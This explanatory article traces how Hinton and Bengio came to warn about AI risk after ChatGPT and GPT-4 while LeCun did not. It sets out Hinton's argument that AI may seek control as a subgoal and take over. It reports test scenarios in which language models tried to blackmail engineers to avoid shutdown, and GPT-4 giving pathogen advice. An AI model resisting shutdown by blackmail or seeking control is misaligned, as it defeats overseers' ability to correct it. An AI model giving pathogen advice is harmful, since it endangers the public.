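# How prominent AI researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT and GPT-4

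## What AI researchers expected before ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary conversation. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next few months several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) said they had changed their minds about how soon machines would match people and how much harm such machines could do. Other equally prominent researchers kept their views.

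The three people most closely associated with the field's methods were also split. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. The citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand.

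In the spring of 2023 Hinton said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*). Bengio said that he felt "lost" (Pringle 2023, *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*). LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The existential threat here is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss of control. All three had worked on neural networks for decades, so ignorance of the technique cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed and LeCun did not.

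### How a large language model works

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words and fragments of words. During training, the network takes in a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure minimises the average of −log p, called the loss, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A network that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. This narrow task can teach a network other skills, because a network predicts the French version of an English sentence better if its parameters encode something about translation. The same holds for arithmetic,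 trivia and computer code.

Much of the progress before 2022 came from scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation while leaving the basic design nearly unchanged. The largest language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion by 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Earlier models had needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task, but GPT-3 was given only a prompt containing an instruction or a few solved examples. On a trivia test, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. The second score was at least as high as that of any other system that answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 scored poorly on some other tests, including one on whether one sentence follows from another.

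GPT-3 was awkward to use, because a model that continues web pages has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described OpenAI's remedy, which has three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate "reward model" that predicts which answer a person would prefer.
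3. An automatic procedure adjusted the language model again and again so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method. The main change, according to OpenAI (2022), was a new set of training conversations in which people wrote both sides.

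Human feedback probably added less ability than the change in users' experience suggests. It mostly made existing abilities easy for ordinary people to use. Ouyang and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 could already summarise code or follow instructions in other languages if the user worded the request carefully. When OpenAI later compared GPT-4 before and after this training on multiple-choice exam questions, the two versions did equally well on average.

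### The releases and the two public statements

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the paper on GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
| January 2022 | Google publishes the paper on LaMDA, a model for conversation (up to 137 billion parameters) |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training the GPT-3.5 model on which it later builds ChatGPT |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT method |
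| April 2022 | Google announces PaLM (540 billion parameters) |
| 28 November 2022 | OpenAI offers developers a new model in what it now names the GPT-3.5 series |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public, free of charge |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Late March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |

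Conversational models existed well before the public used one. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google system trained on 1.56 trillion words of web text and public dialogue. The paper reported that larger models gave more sensible and interesting replies, but that scale alone improved safety and factual accuracy much less. Newspapers covered LaMDA in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed it was sentient. Few scientists agreed, and the public could not freely try the system.

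GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put it around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated American bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, its score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. It did not improve on the essay section of the main American graduate admissions test, and it stayed below the fifth percentile in competitive programming. The widely reported bar exam figure was also too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a 2023 reanalysis by Martinez, which used more representative comparison groups and placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts it reached only the 15th percentile of attorneys. Even on the corrected figures, GPT-4 was far ahead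 of GPT-3.5. OpenAI kept the model's size, data and training method secret, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from scaling and how much from something new.

Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the companies would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, subject to independent audit. The letter cited the risks of propaganda, job losses, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general. Nor did it explain how the pause would be verified, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day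 the news broke, when the letter had just over 1,100 signatures. It has since passed 31,000. Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, the businessman Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign, and neither did LeCun.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are listed first among its signatories. The others include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head the three leading laboratories; OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, according to Roose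 (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not.

These two texts are weak evidence of what any one signatory believed. The statement gives no date, probability or remedy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it alongside someone who expected extinction. For the same reason, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it while their companies kept building the kind of system that the pause letter's signatories wanted to halt.

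### The common view before 2022

Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, most AI researchers thought human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks as well as people, was several decades away or more. Bengio said on *The New Yorker Radio Hour* in 2023 that he and most of his colleagues had expected something like ChatGPT in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in *The Decoder*).

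Both men were describing opinions they had since abandoned, and people tend to remember such changes as sharper than they were. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2022 survey of AI researchers that supports their accounts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When a differently worded question asked about every occupation, the year for the same 50% chance was 2164.

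With dates this distant, existential risk looked like a problem for a later generation. Arguments for worrying about it had already been published. The pause letter cited several, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and a 2022 paper by Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power. Bengio told his interviewer that "a marginal group" had foreseen the danger. He said the rest had not because the timeline seemed long and because people who work on a technology prefer to think that it will be good for humanity. The second explanation is harder to check, and it would apply just as well to researchers who remained calm in 2023.

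### Four things a person can revise

News reports from 2023 tend to run together four separate kinds of change.

Researchers can change their minds about what current systems can do, such as whether GPT-4 reasons or only imitates reasoning, and tests can settle at least part of that question. They can also change their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Current ability bears on a timeline only if one also assumes that the present method will keep improving and isn't missing anything essential, so someone may be astonished by GPT-4 and still think it is the wrong approach to human-level AI.

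Opinions about how dangerous human-level AI would be depend on judgments about whether people could control a system more capable than they are, and how carefully the companies and governments involved would behave. A person's decision to sign a letter, leave a job or change their research also depends on their values and position, and on a guess about whether the act would help.

LeCun's case shows why claims about AI's danger should be kept separate from claims about when human-level AI will arrive. Taylor reported that LeCun called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", whereas Verdict reported that he used the phrase for warnings that human-level AI was imminent. Verdict also reported his estimate that human-level AI would take years or perhaps decades. Hinton's revised estimate in the same period was 5 to 20 years. These ranges overlap, so the two men could have nearly agreed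 on the date even though they disagreed sharply about the danger.

Bengio's explanation for signing the pause letter combines several beliefs. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by his institute, Mila, he cited an "unexpected acceleration" and added, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Acceleration is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but to sign the letter he also had to believe that faster progress is more dangerous and that a public letter might slow it.

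### Evidence and salience

A fact is evidence for a claim if people would be more likely to observe it if the claim were true than if it were false. An update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, in response to something they learned. The size of a reasonable update depends on how strongly the fact favours the claim and whether the person has already taken it into account. For example, hearing a weather forecast from three neighbours who all watched the same broadcast should not change a listener's estimate more than hearing it from one of them.

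Salience is how much a fact occupies someone's attention, whether or not it is new. After a plane crash fills the news for a week, many people feel that flying has become more dangerous, though one crash barely changes the accident rate. A salient fact can still be strong evidence.

A researcher who had followed the literature could learn little from ChatGPT about what AI could do. When it was released in November 2022, the GPT-3 paper was two and a half years old, Google's paper on a conversational model had been out for ten months, and OpenAI had published the training method in March 2022. The underlying model had been finished since early 2022. But a researcher who had never spent an hour with such a system could learn a great deal from the free version in an afternoon.

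ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by early February 2023. This was evidence of demand, and therefore of how much money would go into the next models, but it was almost no evidence of how intelligent ChatGPT was. According to The Decoder, Hinton thought Google had been careful about what it released until Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, set off a race. Someone who had relied on companies to be cautious had good reason to revise their opinion of the danger, even if their view of the technology had not changed.

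GPT-4 gave clearer new evidence about capability, at least to people outside OpenAI. Much of it was less surprising inside the company. Shortly after training began, OpenAI's researchers predicted the model's final loss by extrapolating from models trained with far less computation. Before training ended, they also recorded forecasts of its scores on a set of programming problems, and most proved accurate. But OpenAI listed some capabilities as still hard to predict, including performance on a reasoning task where larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

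## Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind and departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind drew more attention than any other AI researcher's in 2023, and GPT-4 had little to do with starting it. In his last years at Google, he was trying to build computers that worked more like the brain because he expected them to be better than ordinary computers. In February 2023, he decided he had probably been wrong. He left Google at the end of April.

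### The belief he gave up

Hinton took a degree in psychology at Cambridge and began a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1972. He worked on neural networks from then on, though most researchers thought them a curiosity or a waste of time. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that for "49 of the 50 years" he spent on the subject he assumed the brain was the better learner and artificial networks were feeble imitations of it. He therefore always believed that AI would become smarter if it worked more like a brain, he recalls in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*.

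In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, Hinton's most successful method, which engineers now use to train nearly all neural networks, including large language models. The method measures the error in a network's output, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how much a small change in each connection would have reduced that error. It then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. The three researchers pointed out at the time that brains probably do not learn this way, since a brain cannot replay its own calculation in reverse. In Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of November 2023, which Scanlan reprinted with annotations, Hinton calls backpropagation intellectually unsatisfying. He preferred an earlier invention of his, the Boltzmann machine, but admits that backpropagation "just works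 better".

### Mortal computation and the Forward-Forward algorithm

A digital computer stores each connection strength as a number, so any other digital computer that loads the same numbers will behave in the same way. This is expensive because manufacturers have to make the chips very precisely, and the chips use a lot of power to move the numbers and multiply them exactly.

Hinton wanted to store each connection strength in the chip itself, as the conductance of a component, meaning how readily it lets current through. The current through a component equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The circuit can therefore multiply inputs by connection strengths and add the results, which is most of what a neural network does. Hinton told Rothman that such hardware might need 30 watts, about as much as a brain, where existing systems need a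 megawatt.

Analog components differ from chip to chip, however, and backpropagation needs an accurate mathematical description of the calculation before it can run it backwards. Hinton therefore looked for a learning procedure that could do without one. He proposed a candidate in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper of December 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass:

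1. The network processes a real example, such as an image of a handwritten 7 with the label "7" attached. Each layer adjusts its own connections so that its activity on such examples goes up.
2. The network processes a false example, such as the same image with the label "4". Each layer adjusts its connections so that its activity goes down.

Hinton called the quantity that goes up or down "goodness". In the simplest version, it is the sum of the squared activities of the units in the layer, G = Σ yⱼ². The layer estimates the probability that an example is real as σ(G − θ), where θ is a threshold and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. To classify a new image, the researcher runs the network on it with each of the ten possible labels and picks the label that gives the most goodness. Every layer has its own target, so no error signal has to travel back through the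 whole network.

A network with four hidden layers, trained with Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, misread about 1.4% of handwritten digits. Backpropagation gave a similar error rate but needed only about 20 passes through the training data instead of about 60. The forward-forward algorithm did somewhat worse than backpropagation on several other small problems. Hinton thought it might explain something about the brain and be useful where power was scarce, but he did not present it as a rival to backpropagation for training large models.

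He called this kind of computing "mortal" because the learned knowledge works only on the device that learned it. Copying the conductances to another chip is useless when its components behave differently, so the knowledge is lost when the original chip fails. It can be passed on only by training a newer chip to imitate the older one's outputs. Hinton had already worked on distillation, a good way of doing this between digital networks, in which one network learns from the probabilities that another gives to all the possible answers. He compared it to an art teacher telling the class that a painting is a Titian but looks oddly like a Raphael, which is more instructive than the name alone. But teaching is slow even with distillation, as he stressed in the abstract of his Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

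### What happened in early 2023

Hinton had been willing to give up the ability to run exactly the same model on many digital computers in exchange for the low power use of analog hardware. During February 2023 he had what TIME reports as a "slow eureka moment", and came to think that "the digital intelligence we've got now may be better than the brain already". Neither he nor anyone else had found a learning procedure for analog hardware that worked as well as backpropagation at large scale, and being able to run the same model on many machines now seemed to him a great advantage.

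Language models had startled Hinton before then. He told Lazarus he was shocked that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. But he published the Forward-Forward paper in December 2022, eight months after Google announced PaLM and within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so PaLM's explanations had not ended his interest in brain-like machines. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, after the eureka, so its general knowledge, which he mentioned repeatedly that spring, probably confirmed a conclusion he had already reached. That month, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine. By May he was telling Lazarus that there was a "significant chance".

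Hinton later tried another joke on ChatGPT. Fox News had asked for an interview, and he had drafted the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron". ChatGPT explained that he was calling the channel fake news. When he pointed out the space in "oxy moron", it added that he was comparing Fox News to the addictive drug OxyContin. Rothman writes that Hinton was astonished. The explanation impressed him more than a recited fact would have because explaining a new pun requires combining knowledge of spelling, drugs and American television. A few good explanations cannot show how often a model fails, but they are evidence against the belief that such models were decades away from explaining jokes at all.

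Much of the evidence Hinton cited in 2023 was already known. Engineers at Google and elsewhere had for years trained large networks by running copies on many machines and combining the results, and the number of connections in a human brain was a textbook figure. But language models were now giving better answers, and Hinton had looked for an analog method that could compete and had not found one. In February 2023, this led him to put together facts he already had, which can be a good way to change one's mind.

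### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton gave the same argument in nearly every lecture and interview that year. Suppose that N copies of one network start with identical connection strengths, w, and each copy reads different data. Copy number i works out the change Δᵢ that would help it predict its own data better. The copies then exchange their changes and all of them move to

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.

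In ordinary training by backpropagation, a single copy that had read all the data would have reached the same connection strengths, so each copy benefits from text it has never processed. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Hinton told the BBC that it is as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it".

This works only because each connection does the same job in every copy. Hinton explained to Rothman in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that no two brains have matching connections, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. People have to share what they know by talking, which is slow.

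If a copy of a model with a trillion (10¹²) connections sends a 16-bit change for each connection, it sends 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019, from recordings in 17 languages, that speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that rate, the message would take about 13,000 years to speak. Hinton usually gives a rougher figure, such as the trillion bits he cites in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, which would take about 800 years. In a talk transcribed in a set of online notes, *Geoffrey Hinton*, he concludes that the models are "billions of times better than us" at sharing information, and says this was what frightened him.

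These numbers greatly overstate how much knowledge the copies share. Suppose a copy has read a million tokens before it shares its changes. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can be identified with 17 bits, so the whole text, which a person could read aloud in about five days, contains at most 17 million bits. The other copies started from the same connection strengths, so they could have calculated the changes from the text. The 1.6 × 10¹³ bits therefore contain at most 17 million bits of new information, about a million times less.

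The copies save one another the work of reading. If 10,000 copies each read a different million tokens, every copy ends up with what can be learned from ten billion, in the time it takes to read one million. If 10,000 people divided up a library, each would know one shelf well and the rest only from summaries. So a weaker version of the argument holds. The advantage is still very large, and people have no equivalent, but it is at most the number of copies and usually smaller, because much of what can be learned from different batches of text is the same.

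### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton's other technical argument compares what a model knows with its size. In an exchange with CBS's *60 Minutes* that Digital Scholarship reproduces, he said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew far more than any person. He inferred that the model probably has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". In other words, backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

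These figures are rough. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so the trillion was an estimate. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans* (Hamilton, 2023) gives a range of 500 billion to a trillion and reports Hinton saying that GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. In a talk that same week he said a thousand times, according to *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown). Either way, the gap is very large if knowledge means facts that people write down. But a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and recognise faces, and nobody knows how to compare that kind of knowledge with facts about history or chemistry.

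The models had also seen much more text. LaMDA, for example, was trained on 1.56 trillion words, about 1,900 times the 820 million or so that a person would meet by hearing or reading 30,000 words a day for 75 years. A model that knows a thousand times as much as a person may therefore have only read more, rather than learned better. Yann LeCun similarly told Rothman that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed hundreds of engineers and detailed maps of whole cities.

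Hinton answered that critics were making the wrong comparison. A person who learns something quickly already has years of experience, so the fair comparison is with a model that has finished its training. GPT-4 could pick up new things very quickly, much as a physicist absorbs a new experimental result faster than a school pupil can. GPT-3 could already take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so such models don't always need thousands of examples, as critics had charged. This is weaker support for the claim about learning algorithms, because learning from a prompt doesn't change a model's connection strengths, and the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Backpropagation produced this ability to learn quickly from a prompt, but it needed a very large amount of text to do so.

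By 2026 Hinton was arguing that the need for data might shrink. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found an error that it can train on without any new text. He said models could therefore become "hugely smarter without a lot more data" (Fortune, 2026).

One weakness in the argument is that nobody knows what learning algorithm the brain uses. In a conversation published by The Singju Post, Hinton says that scientists still do not understand how a brain decides whether to strengthen or weaken a connection. In his lecture abstracts, he claims that backpropagation scales better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. This compares backpropagation only with procedures that researchers have invented, such as Forward-Forward, and their failure to invent a good one is poor evidence that evolution failed too. In 2023 he often qualified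 his claim that the brain is inferior with "may" or "probably", but he told MIT Technology Review without qualification that digital intelligence was "a new and better form of intelligence", as Hamilton reports.

Hinton conceded to Lazarus that digital systems use far more power than brains. He thinks the brain's low power use matters because it allows the world to support billions of individuals who each go on learning. High power consumption makes a digital system expensive but doesn't limit how intelligent it can become, and a company can supply megawatts to a data centre if the results are worth the money.

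### Why he left Google

The *New York Times* reported Hinton's resignation on 1 May 2023. He thought the article implied he had left to criticise Google, and corrected it on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included the correction and a reply from Jeff Dean, Google's lead AI scientist, who thanked Hinton and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

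He gave Lazarus three reasons:

- He was 75 and was finding technical work harder, because it meant remembering so many fine details.
- He wanted to say good things about Google, and people would believe them more readily if he no longer worked there.
- Employees censor themselves even when the company does not ask them to.

Hinton had worked half-time for Google since 2013. According to TIME, Google offered him a policy role, but he declined, saying he was a scientist with no gift for policy. In June 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people.

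Hinton could have left Google both because of his age and because he wanted to speak freely. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than many news reports suggested, since a 75-year-old with a half-time job might have retired that year anyway. His interviews are better evidence, because he gave up his retirement to repeat an unwelcome argument about his own life's work and told Lazarus he had not slept properly for months.

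Newspapers also reported that he regretted that work. He told the *Times* that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it, but he told Lazarus that he did not really have regrets, because the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote when he chose the work. He had no practical remedy. He told the *Times* that developers should not scale systems up further until they knew whether they could control them, but he did not sign the pause letter because he thought China would carry on regardless.

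### Would a more intelligent machine want control?

The two technical arguments are about learning, and neither shows that a machine that learned faster than people would try to rule them. The abstract for Hinton's Cambridge lecture ends with the claim that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people. In the abstract for a later MIT lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton goes further, arguing that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted control and that the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants it.

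Hinton has a separate reason for thinking that AI might seek control. An AI system that carries out long tasks has to set itself subgoals, just as a traveller to America first has to reach an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a clever enough system will see control as a useful subgoal whatever its designers asked for. Hinton's example is a baby that keeps dropping its spoon so that its mother will pick it up. He argues that cutting the system off from the physical world would not help, because it could persuade people to act for it.

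LeCun rejected this. He told Rothman that the desire to dominate "has to do with testosterone" and has nothing to do with intelligence, and that engineers would find it fairly easy to give machines objectives that match human ones. His remark about testosterone misses the argument, since a system could seek control as a means without enjoying it. The real disagreement is about engineering. An accountant can see that stealing would help pay the mortgage and still not steal, because other goals rule it out. Hinton accepts that an AI system might have such goals too, but he doubts that anyone knows how to instil them reliably, while LeCun expects that engineers will manage it.

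Hinton gave two further reasons to expect trouble even if no one intends it. He argued that if several superhuman systems could copy themselves, the one that made the most copies would crowd out the others, and caring about people might not help it win. This assumes the systems control their own copying, which their owners would have to allow or fail to prevent. In the Edinburgh interview he added that engineers would have to give any intelligent robot some sense of self-preservation so that it wouldn't damage itself, and that this is a first step towards it having its own desires.

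In 2023 there was little observational evidence for this reasoning, but some has appeared since. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a later session in which Hinton, disagreeing with LeCun, cited language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Researchers had designed the scenarios to elicit this behaviour. Such tests show that a model can pursue self-preservation without being asked to, which was the point in dispute, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

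Hinton has been less careful with probabilities. When Lazarus pressed him for the chance that AI would kill billions of people, he first refused to give a number. He then suggested 50%, using what he called a very sloppy version of Pascal, which treats two alternatives as equally likely when one understands very little about them. The rule's answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who listed extinction, a permanent loss of control and a good outcome would give each a probability of one third. Sorensen (2023) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton talks "responsible AI" at a packed Convocation Hall event* that in October 2023 Hinton told an audience of professors and students in Toronto that his best guess was that AI systems would take over, and that he hoped he was wrong.

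## Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI safety

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, became alarmed in the same months as Hinton. He told TIME that they had reached their conclusions "without talking to each other". They had started from different beliefs. Hinton had thought that computers would need to work more like brains. Bengio had thought that neural networks still lacked deliberate reasoning, and he was trying to add it. He described how his views changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he published on his website in August 2023.

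### What he believed before ChatGPT

Bengio began graduate work in the mid-1980s, hoping that a few simple principles would explain intelligence much as a few laws explain physics. In 2003, he showed that a neural network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word, which is how large language models still learn. For most of his career he gave no thought to harmful uses of his work, because it was academic and his systems were far below human ability.

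As companies began to build products on neural networks in the 2010s, Bengio thought more about the technology's effects on society. He worked on medical and climate applications and helped to start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. He was best known for warning about autonomous weapons, as the title of Bilefsky's New York Times profile, *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About "Killer Robots"* (2019), suggests. He did not expect machines to escape human control soon. He said in MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and that "we're missing something big". He worried more about misuse than about "computers taking over the world", though he also thought people should discuss such risks.

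In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a very capable machine may do terrible things in pursuit of the goal they did write down. Bengio later explained this to a US Senate subcommittee by comparing a goal to a contract (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). No contract can cover every circumstance, so one party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Similarly, an AI system could understand what its designers meant and still do only what they specified.

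Bengio writes in the August essay that he accepted Russell's argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career, and he continued the same research. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. The networks in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them.

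Most of this reasoning depended on when human-level AI would arrive. If it were near, it would probably resemble existing systems, and there would be little time to enjoy the benefits first. Even if it were distant, that was a poor reason to change nothing. In an autumn 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio agreed that his earlier forecast had been 20 to 100 years. The near end of that range fell within his students' careers, and nobody could promise that the problem Russell described would take less than 20 years to solve. One of those students, David Krueger, was already very concerned about it.

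### System 2 and the missing ingredient

Bengio describes what neural networks lacked using a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, such as recognising a face or completing a familiar phrase. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or checking whether two statements contradict each other, which involves working through steps and keeping track of intermediate results.

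Neural networks were good at System 1 tasks. A language model like the original ChatGPT does the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the question is, so unless it writes out intermediate steps, its answer is rather like a person's first impression. It also produces each token before producing the rest of the answer, and learning to predict text does little to make it go back and look for mistakes.

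Bengio traces his research on System 2 to work he did on attention almost a decade before the essay. Attention is a mechanism that selects which parts of the input a network uses at each step. Other researchers later built the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and GPT-4, around attention. By 2023 Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap.

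Bengio thought human-level AI needed both intuition and reasoning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that researchers had mostly worked out intuition, and his own research led him to think that a breakthrough in reasoning could be close. The progress therefore alarmed him even though he believed reasoning was still missing. In his Senate testimony, he said that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while he and LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. He nevertheless agreed with Hinton about the danger.

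Outsiders could not check the part of this argument that rested on Bengio's unfinished research, and scientists often overrate methods they have invented. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his observation that GPT-4 reasoned better than ChatGPT, apparently without any new principle. If more computation and data were enough to improve reasoning, perhaps no new method was needed. But a short timeline followed in either case, because companies would reach human-level AI by spending more or by finding the missing method, unless both approaches failed.

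Bengio was right that the gap in reasoning could close soon. In September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through long chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI built it by further training a large language model, with no obvious use of Bengio's new method.

### From looking for failures to signing the pause letter

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found odd cases where its answers were incoherent, and took them as a sign that it was still far from System 2 thinking. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually did. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. He cited no experiment for this, and he told the Senate more cautiously that ChatGPT "can feel human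 to many of us".

ChatGPT's fluency contradicted one of Bengio's earlier beliefs. In an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of conversations with AI researchers, he had said a computer could hardly get the meaning of words from reading lots of text. It also needed to connect sentences with real things, through images, video or a robot's surroundings. ChatGPT had learned from text alone, yet he now thought it could in most cases produce at least "the appearance of reasoning", despite its mistakes.

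When GPT-4 followed, Bengio saw clear progress on System 2 abilities. He could only infer the cause, but he thought the model probably had the same basic design and had improved through more computation, longer training, and more or better data.

He signed the pause letter at the end of that month, and the Future of Life Institute listed him first among the signatories. At the time he was worried mainly about what people would do with the technology. In a post explaining his signature, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he cited political manipulation and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. He also thought competition after ChatGPT was making companies less open and less careful. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk associated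 with "long-termism", which gives great moral weight to the far future, and wrote that harm to people alive today was "much more tangible".

He then read more AI safety research and reached what he calls a critically important conclusion, that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He also looked for people who could prove him wrong. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had talked to people who expected things to be fine. Those conversations helped him understand the arguments but did not reassure him.

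### What he came to fear

One of three recurring worries in Bengio's writing from the spring and summer of 2023 was that large language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge that malicious people could use. In his testimony, he cited reports that people without expertise had gotten GPT-4 to give advice on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

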